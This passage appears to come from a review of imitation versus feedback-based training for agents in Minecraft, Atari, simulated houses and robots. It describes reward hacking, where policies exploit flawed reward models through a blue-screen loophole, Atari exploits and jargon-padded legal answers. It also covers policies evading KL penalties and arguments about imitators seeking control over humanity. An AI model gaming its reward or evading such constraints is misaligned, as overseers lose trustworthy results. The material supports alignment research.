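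Ryu and colleagues also chose the criteria, which affect the scores. Human judges in 2022 thought that GoUp made waterfalls about as often as people did. Under the new criteria, GoUp scores 36% and people score 100%, probably because the waterfall has to be in view at the end and GoUp tended to freeze underwater after pouring. For Mirror, reaching the time limit counted as taking the picture, so an agent that never decided to stop could still pass. Nobody has yet asked human judges to compare Mirror's waterfalls with the others.

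The table also doesn't show that planning with video is better than cloning in general, because the clone is from 2022 and Mirror builds on a much newer and larger model. The clone did have the advantage in Minecraft data, though, since its pretraining included 70,000 hours of web video. A fairer test would train a clone from the same video model on the same recordings.

None of the learned agents completed a pen or a house in any of the eleven worlds. Limited memory may be part of the reason. When Mirror's planner generates a plan, its direct input covers only the last eight seconds of play, while the average demonstrator spent six and a half minutes on a house.

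## How feedback-based training works and what it takes from the clone

Unlike DAgger, IQ-Learn and the other repairs to cloning, feedback-based training learns from people's judgments, but it still relies heavily on a clone.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure for language models:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations, which produces a clone.
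2. Sample pairs of answers from the clone, ask people which answer in each pair they prefer, and train a reward model to predict their choices.
3. Train the policy by reinforcement learning to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the clone.

The same steps work for an agent in Minecraft, with pairs of videos in place of pairs of answers.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

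The reward model gives each attempt y a number r(y). The Bradley-Terry formula, which R2S-Eval also uses to rank robots, turns two of these numbers into a prediction of the judge's choice:

P(judge prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Training lowers the average of −log P for the choices that judges made, which is the same kind of loss as in cloning. The loss depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change it.

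Suppose a waterfall attempt earns 0 if the agent ignores the water, 1 if it pours the water but takes a bad picture, and 3 if it does both well. According to the formula, judges prefer a waterfall with a bad picture to no waterfall 73% of the time, and a waterfall with a good picture to one with a bad picture 88% of the time.

Judges can compare only what the clone does. Suppose it ignores the water in 90% of attempts, pours and photographs badly in 9%, and does both well in 1%. If judges see random pairs of its attempts, both attempts ignore the water in 81% of the pairs, and only 2% of the pairs include a good waterfall. At the price of the 2022 BASALT evaluation, a thousand comparisons would cost almost $5,000, and only about 20 of them would show anything about what a good attempt looks like.

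Selecting the pairs deliberately may help, but on some tasks Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that it worked less well than choosing them at random. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, they trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most.

Whole episodes can also be hard to compare. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked with agents that follow people's instructions in a simulated playhouse, where two episodes may involve completely different requests. The team asked raters to watch one episode and mark the moments when the agent made progress or a mistake. Raters made about 14 marks per five-minute episode, and over five million in total. The reward model learned to score the situation after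 a positive mark above the situation before it, and the reverse for a negative mark. The reward for each step is then the change in this score,

r_t = U(x_(t+1)) − U(x_t),

where U is the reward model's score and x_t is everything the agent has observed up to time t. In MakeWaterfall, a reward like this could give the agent credit at the moment it pours. A single verdict on the whole video wouldn't show which of its 1,680 steps had mattered.

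### The penalty for leaving the clone

In the third step, training looks for the policy π that maximises

average r(y) − b · KL(π ‖ clone),

where b sets the strength of the penalty. The order inside the KL divergence is the reverse of the order in cloning, so the policy pays heavily for doing something that the clone rarely does, but it can drop the clone's bad habits fairly cheaply.

Besides keeping the policy where the reward model is reliable, the penalty stops it from collapsing into a single high-scoring answer, as Rafailov and colleagues point out. They also restate a known formula for the policy that achieves the maximum:

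π*(y) = clone(y) · e^(r(y)/b) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all possible attempts, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Applied to the waterfall clone, the formula gives these results.

| | Clone | b = 1 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the water (reward 0) | 90% | 67% | 16% |
| Pours, photographs badly (reward 1) | 9% | 18% | 12% |
| Does both well (reward 3) | 1% | 15% | 72% |
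| Average reward | 0.12 | 0.63 | 2.28 |
| KL divergence from the clone | 0 | 0.33 nats | 2.84 nats |

With b = 0.5, for example, the good attempts have a weight of 0.01 × e⁶ ≈ 4.03 out of a total of 5.60, so training raises their share from 1% for the clone to 72% for the policy.

The clone already produced all three behaviours, however. If it never made a good waterfall, the weight would be 0 × e⁶ = 0, and no choice of b or size of reward could raise it. If one in a million of its attempts produced a good waterfall, b = 0.5 would raise that share only to about 0.03%. A smaller b would raise it further in theory, but the policy has to produce a good waterfall before training can reinforce it, and that could take a million attempts.

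In practice the limit is a little less strict than in the formula. A neural network rarely gives any key press a probability of exactly zero, so "never" means too rarely to turn up during training. The policy can also combine steps the clone did take into an attempt the clone never made. If judges reward partial success, training can first make pouring common, and the agent then gets many more chances to find a good viewpoint.

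A clone isn't always necessary either. Christiano and colleagues started from an untrained policy, with no demonstrations and no penalty, and taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. People compared clips one or two seconds long, and even random movement probably produces some clips that look slightly more like a backflip than others. By contrast, random key presses in Minecraft almost never produce anything that looks like part of a house.

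### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, skips both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It works by turning the formula for the best policy around:

r(y) = b · log[π*(y) / clone(y)] + b · log Z.

The last term is the same for every attempt at a given task, so it cancels when two attempts are compared. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes

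P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(g(A) − g(B))), where g(y) = b · log[π(y) / clone(y)].

This contains only the policy and the clone. DPO adjusts the policy until these probabilities fit the judges' choices.

We can check the algebra against the waterfall table. With b = 1, the share of good attempts rises from 1% to 14.9%, so g = log 14.9 = 2.7. The share of bad pictures rises from 9% to 18.2%, so g = log 2.02 = 0.7. The difference is 2, which equals the difference between the rewards of 3 and 1.

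Each training step raises the probability of the preferred attempt and lowers that of the other, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the penalty still applies implicitly, because the formula includes the clone's probabilities.

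DPO is simpler and takes less compute, but in its basic form it uses a fixed set of comparisons, usually between the clone's answers. As the policy changes, nobody judges its new behaviour unless the developer collects more comparisons.

### What judgments add to imitation

In the reinforcement-learning version, the policy trains on its own attempts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses this as the difference from supervised fine-tuning. If an agent keeps falling into ravines, those episodes get low scores, so training discourages both falling in and staying at the bottom. DAgger needs a person to name the right action in each situation the policy reaches, while a judge only has to recognise that one episode went better than another. Because the judge doesn't name the right action, the agent has to find its own way out of the ravine, and the reward model has to score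 those episodes sensibly.

Judges can also teach behaviour that would be very hard to demonstrate. To demonstrate the backflip, for example, a person would have to set the forces in the robot's joints. The contractors who judged other tasks for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per comparison, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' experience.

Comparisons also show explicitly what not to do, which recordings don't. For example, a judge can prefer the agent that left the villagers alone. DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team also added artificial bad examples. For about a third of episodes, the team created a second version that either swapped in another episode's instruction or replaced the agent's words with words from elsewhere. This trained the reward model to give lower scores to behaviour that didn't fit the request, which should help against policies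 that act on the scene and ignore the instruction.

Finally, judgments can take a policy beyond its demonstrators' average by concentrating it on the best of what the clone does. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, put a limit on the improvement. If the quality of the clone's attempts follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then a policy at most K nats from the clone can improve the average by no more than

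σ · √(2K).

An average two standard deviations above the clone's therefore takes at least 2 nats, and three standard deviations take at least 4.5.

Best-of-N sampling comes close to this limit without further training of the policy. It takes N attempts from the clone and keeps the one with the highest reward model score. The KL divergence from the clone is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 3.6 nats for N = 100, so the limit is 2.7 standard deviations. With a perfect reward model, the best of 100 attempts is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. But reward models make errors, so selecting for high scores also selects attempts whose scores are too high.

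### When the policy exploits the reward model

Suppose the clone in the waterfall example has a fourth behaviour. In one attempt in a thousand, it ends the episode with its face in the water, so moving blue fills the screen. Judges would give this 0, but they never saw it, and the reward model happens to give it 4.

| | Clone | b = 1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the water | 89.9% | 64% | 10% | 0% |
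| Pours, photographs badly | 9% | 17% | 8% | 0% |
| Does both well | 1% | 14% | 47% | 15% |
| Fills the screen with blue | 0.1% | 4% | 35% | 84% |
| Average score from the reward model | 0.12 | 0.76 | 2.88 | 3.84 |
| Average true reward | 0.12 | 0.61 | 1.49 | 0.46 |

The reward model's score rises as the penalty weakens, but the true reward peaks and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is specification gaming with a learned reward function instead of a hand-written one.

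Testing the reward model on the clone's attempts might not reveal the problem, because the model judges 999 in a thousand correctly and a few hundred test videos may not include a blue screen. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the reward model ranks two common answers correctly but overrates a third that the original model gives only 2% of the time. Training then shifts probability towards the third.

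#### The classic measurement

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimised a clone against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored it.

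The gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the clone. With d = √KL, it followed these curves:

- best-of-N sampling: d · (α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d · (α − β log d).

Here α describes the early improvement and β the later damage. For best-of-N, the peak is at d = α/(2β). Results improved with larger reward models and more comparisons, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely more accurate than guessing.

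The penalty is popular, but it helped no more than stopping the training early would have. At any given distance from the clone, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Ordinary random error in the reward model can't fully explain the fall. Suppose the model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. An attempt that scores 2 points above average then has an expected true reward 1 point above average. The true reward rises half as fast as the score, but it still rises. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as overrating one particular behaviour.

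An imperfect reward model therefore doesn't always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount and so ranks them correctly. It also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which the true reward could rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the reward model's errors.

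#### More recent measurements

DPO has the same problem, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 as judge and found that the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also described DPO and similar methods.

Rewards based on written marking criteria can fail this way too. In a medical experiment, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of training and then declined, while the score that training was maximising climbed to 72%. In a science experiment, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

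The damage can begin early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked a language model as it was trained on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its reward rose, but its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, on a set of 320 questions, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right. The answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The recorded KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007, but training logs often average it over the words of an answer, in which case the total for a whole answer would be much larger.

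More comparisons delay the problem, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The largest true improvement a policy reached before declining grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If this relationship held exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise that improvement by only about 40%. The exact curve is uncertain, because log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, but M and √M fitted much worse.

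Their theory also implies that the KL divergence allowed for a policy should grow in line with log M, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 extra nats. They tested the law by selecting and reweighting answers from a fixed model. It is still unknown whether the law holds for reinforcement learning with human judges.

#### Keeping the reward model up to date

A developer can ask people to judge the policy's new behaviour as it appears. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments with the game Pong, when the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. Judges would have seen those volleys if they had kept making comparisons as the agent trained.

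According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, Wolf and colleagues found that retraining the reward model on updated feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. The survey also reports that reward models that reason before giving a score did better than simpler ones on validation tests, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy trained against them.

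Another option is to check a random sample of answers with a more reliable judge during training. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tested such audits and found that frequent ones reduced the policy's undeserved reward. Averaging several reward models may not remove their errors. The same paper cites earlier findings that reward models built from the same pretrained model tend to make the same mistakes, so they may all overrate the blue screen.

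### Is a human clone the cautious choice?

A clone that gets no further training has no reward model to exploit. Some researchers therefore see imitation as the cautious way to build capable AI systems, and feedback-based training as riskier. In his Arbital essay *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano describes the appeal of a system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Such a system "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it won't carry out an elaborate plan to take over the world unless the user would have done so in its place.

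Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, make the same case for very advanced imitators. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. Training pushes an imitator towards accurate imitation, and a system that both gained such control and accepted extinction would be a terrible imitation of a person.

The usual counterargument is that something dangerous could develop inside the predictor. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, the predictor must decide what to pay attention to in order to predict well. The part that makes these decisions aims to predict accurately, and might seek control over humanity to do so. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's decisions have only ever affected a calculation inside a computer. The simplest model of their effects leaves out the outside world, so the part would have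 no reason to make plans involving it.

Christiano proposed a stranger version, in which a predictor might give substantial weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data and will insert a harmful "mistake" at a well-chosen moment. Cohen and Hutter answer that these beings would need a distribution over the worlds worth influencing to pick out ours. A predictor could use that distribution without the beings, which makes for a simpler hypothesis. Both replies depend on which hypotheses a learning system treats as simple, and that is hard to check in a real neural network.

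#### When the machine can't copy the person

Christiano's own objection in *Against mimicry* is more practical. Suppose a person trying to stack some blocks succeeds in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

The user wants slow, successful stacking, but the person never stacks slowly, so the KL divergence from a robot that does to the person is infinite. The person fails 5% of the time, so a robot that always fails has a divergence of only log(1/0.05) ≈ 3 nats. By this measure, the best imitation is to fail every time. Reversing the divergence doesn't help, because the robot can't match the fast successes and can only improve its fit to the failures.

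An ordinary clone predicts motor commands one step at a time, so training wouldn't push it towards failure this directly. The example applies better to methods that match whole episodes. Still, it shows that "do what the person would do" is not a clear instruction for a machine that can't do it. Cohen and Hutter assume an imitator good enough to pass for human. Christiano expects that even machines with many superhuman abilities will fall short of people in some respects, and the disagreement is largely about whether those shortfalls matter.

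His fallback is to maximise something, such as a rater's score for how well the robot reproduces the intended behaviour. A rater would prefer slow stacking to a collapsed pile. This is essentially feedback-based training, and he acknowledges that it brings back the problems of maximisation.

#### When the policy exploits the clone's uncertainty

Many developers hope to get the benefits of both by maximising a reward while staying close to a human clone. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this may fail because the clone only approximates the people it learned from. (The lead author also co-wrote the defence of imitation. He considers an imitator safe when it acts by itself, but not as the only restraint on a policy that searches for reward.)

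A policy can have a small KL divergence from the clone but a large one from people, even when the divergence from people to the clone is small. Suppose people never attack villagers, but the clone gives attacking a probability of 0.1% because the recordings don't rule it out. The divergence from people to the clone is only 0.001 nats, so by this measure the clone is an excellent copy. A policy that also attacks 0.1% of the time has zero divergence from the clone, but its divergence from people is infinite because it does something they never do.

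The penalty also allows rare behaviour to become much more common. Suppose the clone would do something harmful in one episode in a billion. A policy that does it in 11% of episodes, and otherwise acts exactly like the clone, is only 2 nats from the clone. Training would move the policy there only if the reward model strongly favoured the harmful behaviour, but the penalty is meant to protect against such cases.

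Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result about an idealised imitator whose predictions combine every computable explanation of its data, with more weight on simpler ones. In an unprecedented situation, this imitator assigns some probability to the demonstrator starting to follow a simple new pattern. A policy can exploit this by waiting for such a situation and then switching to a pattern that earns nearly the maximum reward. The policy's KL divergence from the imitator depends on how simple the event and the reward function are, and barely at all on how well the demonstrators behaved. More data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer, which it does extremely slowly.

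To look for this in practice, the researchers had a language model, Mixtral, write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher's side to make the student's replies sound positive, as measured by an automatic sentiment score. They limited the teacher's divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, which was apparently better than risking a negative reply. The first few silences used up much of the teacher's allowance, but later ones used very little, because a model that has just seen several empty replies predicts another. The clones that copied their own last action had a similar weakness. With 10 nats, the teacher also moved toward silence, but less successfully. When GPT-3.5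 compared the conversations, it chose the original model over the trained teacher in 85% of cases at 10 nats and 89% at 20.

A policy can always do something that the original model does once in 22,000 conversations while diverging from it by only 10 nats, since e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. They also found that silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence. They therefore recommend limiting the total over an episode, because the average per word can look reassuringly small.

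There are several reasons not to read too much into this. The theorem is about an ideal reasoner that nobody can build. The experiment confirmed that a policy can redirect its reference model to a simple pattern while incurring little penalty, but not the theorem's further claim that policies with near-maximal reward tend to be simple. The reward was also crude. A reward model trained on human comparisons of whole conversations would probably give a silent teacher a low score, so the policy would have had no reason to become silent. An imperfect penalty can also still be useful. Gao and colleagues found real improvement at small distances from the clone, before the decline began.

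Cohen and colleagues also don't recommend replacing the KL divergence with another measure. They show that total variation distance, a common alternative, would be worse even with a perfect clone, because it lets only the actions that maximise the flawed reward become more likely.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the clone's single best guess about the demonstrator with a set of plausible models, and giving each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. They describe this as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". If three models put the chance of attacking a villager at 2%, 1% and 0%, an ordinary average gives 1%, which a policy can amplify. The lowest value is 0%, so a policy with a finite penalty can never attack.

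The lowest values usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If one model gives turning left 60% and turning right 40%, and another gives the reverse, each direction gets 40% and the system asks for help 20% of the time. As long as the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, a system that stays close to this cautious clone is guaranteed to be at least as close to the demonstrator. The idea resembles SeqRejectron, which stops when its validators disagree.

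So far this method exists only in theory. It can't be computed exactly, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse approximating it with a handful of separately trained networks where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the networks might miss the same possibility. A policy that avoids everything a person might never do would also lose some of the improvement that makes feedback worth collecting.

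## Clones against feedback-trained agents in games, simulated worlds and robots

Adding feedback to a clone helped more in some experiments than in others. In a simulated house, feedback roughly doubled the clone's success on one task. In BASALT, two agents designed to use human preferences scored about the same as the clone.

### Nine Atari games

An early comparison comes from Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. Some agents only imitated an expert game tester, some learned only from preferences between pairs of 1.7-second clips, and some started as clones and then trained on preferences. (The clones used a slightly unusual loss, which pushes the estimated value of the demonstrator's action above that of every other action by a fixed margin.)

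The demonstrations took between 12 and 84 minutes per game. The largest feedback budget was 6,800 comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues assume a person can make 750 comparisons an hour, so this would take about nine hours. In most runs, however, a program made the comparisons using the hidden game score.

Adding preferences to demonstrations beat the clone in every game except Private Eye. In six games it did so even with the smallest budget, about 1,100 comparisons. (The abstract puts the total at seven games out of nine.)

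Agents trained on preferences alone made no progress in Private Eye or Montezuma's Revenge. An agent has to get many things right before it scores in these games, so an untrained agent almost never scores, and nearly every pair of clips shows two agents achieving nothing. With demonstrations, the agent reached places where clips differed. In games like these, a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement. Demonstrations also typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

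The table gives average scores with the full budget. The agents in the last column also learned from automatic comparisons, which ranked clips of the demonstrator above clips of the initial clone.

| Game | Demonstrator | Preferences only | Demonstrations and preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Q∗bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
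| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |

In Pong, the demonstrator usually lost and never did better than a draw, so a perfect clone would usually have lost too. The trained agents won by a wide margin. In Enduro, the demonstrations hurt the agent's performance because the demonstrator played worse than the agent could learn to play from preferences.

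But in six of the nine games, the agent trained on both kinds of data scored below its demonstrator, sometimes far below. The clones were fairly easy to beat in these experiments, since each had to learn to see and play from at most 84 minutes of recordings.

Ibarz and colleagues also hired people with no background in reinforcement learning to make the comparisons. The results were similar to those from the program's comparisons in most games but clearly worse in three. In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although dying loses no points, and the agent became passive. The judges also made random mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons.

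In Atari, the judges' preference for staying alive counts as an error because the score defines success. A task like BuildVillageHouse has no score to check their judgments against, so it would be much harder to tell whether a judge had made a mistake or wanted something else.

In another test, the researchers froze the reward model from a successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In Private Eye, Montezuma's Revenge and Hero, the new agent found loopholes in the reward model, and its true score fell while the predicted reward rose. The researchers saw no lasting exploitation when judges kept labelling the agent's new behaviour during training.

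### A simulated playhouse

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team worked on tasks with no score in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Two players share a simulated house for five minutes. The setter makes requests, such as "take the tissue roll and put it on the bathtub", or asks questions about the room, and the solver responds.

The team first trained a clone on recordings of people playing both roles, then had people play as setters with the clone as solver. In some of these episodes, a second person watched and took over when the clone was failing. Raters marked moments of progress and mistakes in 364,690 episodes, some with two human players, and made 5,104,000 marks. The episodes would add up to about 30,000 hours of play if each lasted the full five minutes, though raters could skip through the videos.

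The reward model learned from these marks by comparing pairs of moments within the same episode, excluding any pair with both positive and negative marks between them. When there were no marks between two moments, training pushed their scores together so that uneventful stretches would earn little reward.

Reinforcement learning also needed somebody to make the requests. The team recreated the start of a recorded episode and replayed the human setter's words and movements while the agent acted freely. This saved a great deal of human time, but a replayed setter can't react, so an agent that asks "the white ball or the red one?" may never get an answer.

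The agent started as a clone and kept cloning the human recordings while it trained on the reward. The continued cloning probably had much of the effect of a KL penalty. The team found that only the part of the policy that decides when to speak needed an explicit penalty.

In a scripted test, the agent had to put one object next to another. After about 700,000 training updates, further cloning on the same recordings didn't raise the success rate, but adding reinforcement learning from feedback roughly doubled it. The feedback-trained agent, with 71 million parameters, also beat a clone with 165 million.

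People then judged the agents on 162 difficult situations taken from real episodes, with ten attempts at each. The feedback-trained agent again beat both clones and finished tasks faster. It improved more on physical tasks than on answering questions. In live play it succeeded 89% of the time. The paper reports this as both 92% and 93% of the human rate, which implies that people succeeded about 96% or 97% of the time.

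The team also trained agents on hand-written rewards for six scripted tasks, such as lifting an object or counting. These agents did well on the scripted tasks but poorly in the situations judged by people, probably because six narrow tests don't cover the variety of things people ask for. A reward can therefore be correct for the tasks it covers and still be a bad substitute for human judgment.

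The experiment doesn't show whether feedback was the best use of the raters' time. One clone trained for longer on the same recordings and stopped improving, and a larger clone had more parameters but no comparable extra human data. Nobody trained a clone on hundreds of thousands of additional demonstrations to see whether it would catch up with the feedback-trained agent.

A smaller experiment repeated the whole cycle on requests to build a tower. After one round of feedback on 55,000 episodes and another on 66,000, the agent scored higher than people at this task. Those 121,000 episodes are a lot of data for one skill, about 10,000 hours at five minutes each.

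### BASALT entries with no visible gain

The team NotYourRL based its 2021 BASALT entry on the method from the Atari experiments. It ran out of time to collect human judgments, so a program generated the preferences with three rules:

- Prefer a clip of a human player to a clip of the agent.
- Prefer a clip of the agent to a clip of random actions.
- Prefer a clip from later in an episode to an earlier one.

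The resulting reward model predicted the preferred clip with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but Shah and colleagues report that training on it produced no visible improvement. The team instead submitted a policy trained only by imitation, which came third.

The accuracy figure is weak evidence that the model learned the task, because a model can follow these rules without learning anything about it. An untrained agent's view jerks around, so smooth camera movement alone might identify most of the human clips. The third rule might teach the model to reward a half-empty inventory, or anything else that tends to appear late in an episode. Shah and colleagues suggest that the examples were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task, and expect that real human feedback would have worked better. Ibarz and colleagues also used automatic comparisons, but with their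 full budget they combined 1,000 of these with 6,800 comparisons based on the game score.

Two teams in 2022 designed their agents to learn from human preferences. KAIROS trained a reward model on comparisons between videos of its agent and combined that reward with IQ-Learn. It also penalised the policy for fitting the demonstrations badly and for changing too much between rounds. KABasalt planned to clone first and then train on a reward model. KAIROS scored −0.36 on average and KABasalt −0.38, compared with −0.32 for the organisers' clone.

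These gaps are tiny. KAIROS trailed the clone by about 1% of the 3.65 points between the random agent and the average human, and KABasalt trailed it by less than 2%. KAIROS was slightly ahead of the clone on two of the four tasks and behind on the other two. Judges also called many comparisons a draw.

When the organisers retrained the finalists' agents, they also allowed only ten hours of human feedback and four days on one graphics processor for all four tasks together. Comparisons in the official evaluation took about five minutes each, so ten hours would allow about 120, or 30 per task. Shorter clips would allow many more, but a 1.7-second clip of a Minecraft player seldom shows anything worth judging. In the language-model experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing.

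Practice time was also limited. A day per task at Minecraft's normal speed allows about 1.7 million steps, or 288 full five-minute attempts at the waterfall task, while each Atari agent practised for 50 million steps. Teams could fit in more steps by running the game faster, but the pretrained VPT model is slow.

The KABasalt team spent much of its effort on engineering. According to Milani and colleagues, its main contribution was to connect VPT to existing software for imitation and reinforcement learning, which involved many problems such as incompatible interfaces. The team was still developing its method after the competition. Its score is therefore weak evidence about how well a fully working preference-based method can perform.

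The BASALT entries suggest that a few hours of feedback won't fix a weak clone, though they don't show that feedback is useless in Minecraft. The Playhouse clone was often competent before anyone rated it, so raters had plenty of successes to mark. The 2022 BASALT clone never made a waterfall in the tests by Ryu and colleagues, so its judges would have had few waterfalls, if any, to prefer.

### Robots that practise after cloning

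More recent evidence comes from robots whose cloned policies already work fairly well. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence improved a large vision-language-action model at folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. The model had been pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and the company then trained it on demonstrations of each task.

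The robot next attempted the task many times. People labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, and on some attempts an operator took over to correct mistakes. A second network, the value function, learned from all these attempts to estimate how many steps remained until success, with a large penalty for attempts that failed. It then scored each action by whether the robot got ahead of schedule over the next N steps:

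advantage = (steps left now) − (steps left N steps later) − N.

The robot takes 50 steps a second and N is 50, so N steps take one second. Suppose the value function predicts 1,000 more steps, and a second later it predicts 930. The advantage is 1,000 − 930 − 50 = 20, which means the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the second prediction is 980 instead, the advantage is −30.

Actions above a threshold get the label "positive". The company generally set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own actions passed, and labelled all human corrections positive. The policy then trained on every action, good and bad, by ordinary supervised learning, with the label as an extra input. In use, the label is always set to "positive", which gives

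π(a | o, positive) ∝ π(a | o) · P(positive | o, a).

For example, suppose a robot picks up a shirt by the collar 20% of the time and by the sleeve 80% of the time. If 90% of the collar grips and 30% of the sleeve grips have positive labels, the new policy uses the collar 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24) = 43% of the time. This is still a form of cloning, but it copies the better behaviour from a mixture of human and robot data. Like other methods that reweight a clone, it can't learn the right action if that action never occurs in the data.

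Practice more than doubled the policy's successes per hour on espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved its failures. The company also ran experiments over two rounds of practice.

| Task | New attempts per round | Result after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300, without corrections | 50% more successes per hour, with success above 90% |
| Cardboard boxes | 600 without corrections and 360 with them | Twice as many successes per hour, with about 90% success at folding and labelling |
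| One T-shirt, collar facing up | 600, without corrections | 97% success |

The T-shirt experiments are the clearest evidence for feedback, because they used no new demonstrations or corrections, only people's labels for the outcome of each attempt. In the collar experiment, the researchers deliberately laid out the shirt in a way that often made the earlier policy fail.

Amin and colleagues found that correcting a robot by taking control disrupts the task, and that even experts do it inconsistently. These corrections can fix large mistakes but do little for subtler qualities such as speed, which the robot improved through its own practice.

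The number of attempts is hard to convert into human hours. With a ten-minute limit, 960 box attempts would take up to 160 hours of robot time per round. People had to reset the scene and judge the result, but they didn't have to steer the robot throughout. The improvement also wasn't steady, as box assembly became slower after the first round before it doubled in speed.

The learning method mattered too. When Amin and colleagues used the same robot data with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, they had trouble improving on their starting policy. An attempt to use feedback may therefore fail because of the algorithm, which is another reason not to conclude much from the BASALT entries. Other groups have begun to adopt Physical Intelligence's method, and *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts it for a humanoid robot in shops.

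#### Learning from the moment before a takeover

Small amounts of data can be enough for a narrow task. In *ReF-HIL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with 20 successful demonstrations for each of five tasks on a real robot arm, including unscrewing a bottle cap and inserting a plug. The robot then practised while a person corrected it. It reached 90% success without help after 18 to 63 minutes of active training, depending on the task, and its final success rates ranged from 91.7% to 100%.

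When a person takes over from the robot, Luo and colleagues' method lowers the estimated value of up to ten actions (one second of movement) just before the takeover. The robot therefore learns that those actions were a mistake as well as how to recover from them. They report better overall learning efficiency and higher success rates than several alternatives, including HG-DAgger, which imitates the corrections without learning from rewards.

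They also keep the robot close to human behaviour in a different way from a KL penalty. A network learns which actions resemble what people did in a given situation, and this defines a region around the human actions. Training pulls the robot back when it leaves this region, but within it the robot can choose whichever action has the highest estimated value, with no penalty for differing from the demonstrator. This suits a demonstrator who does roughly the right thing but not very well.

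#### Tasks with a clear test for success

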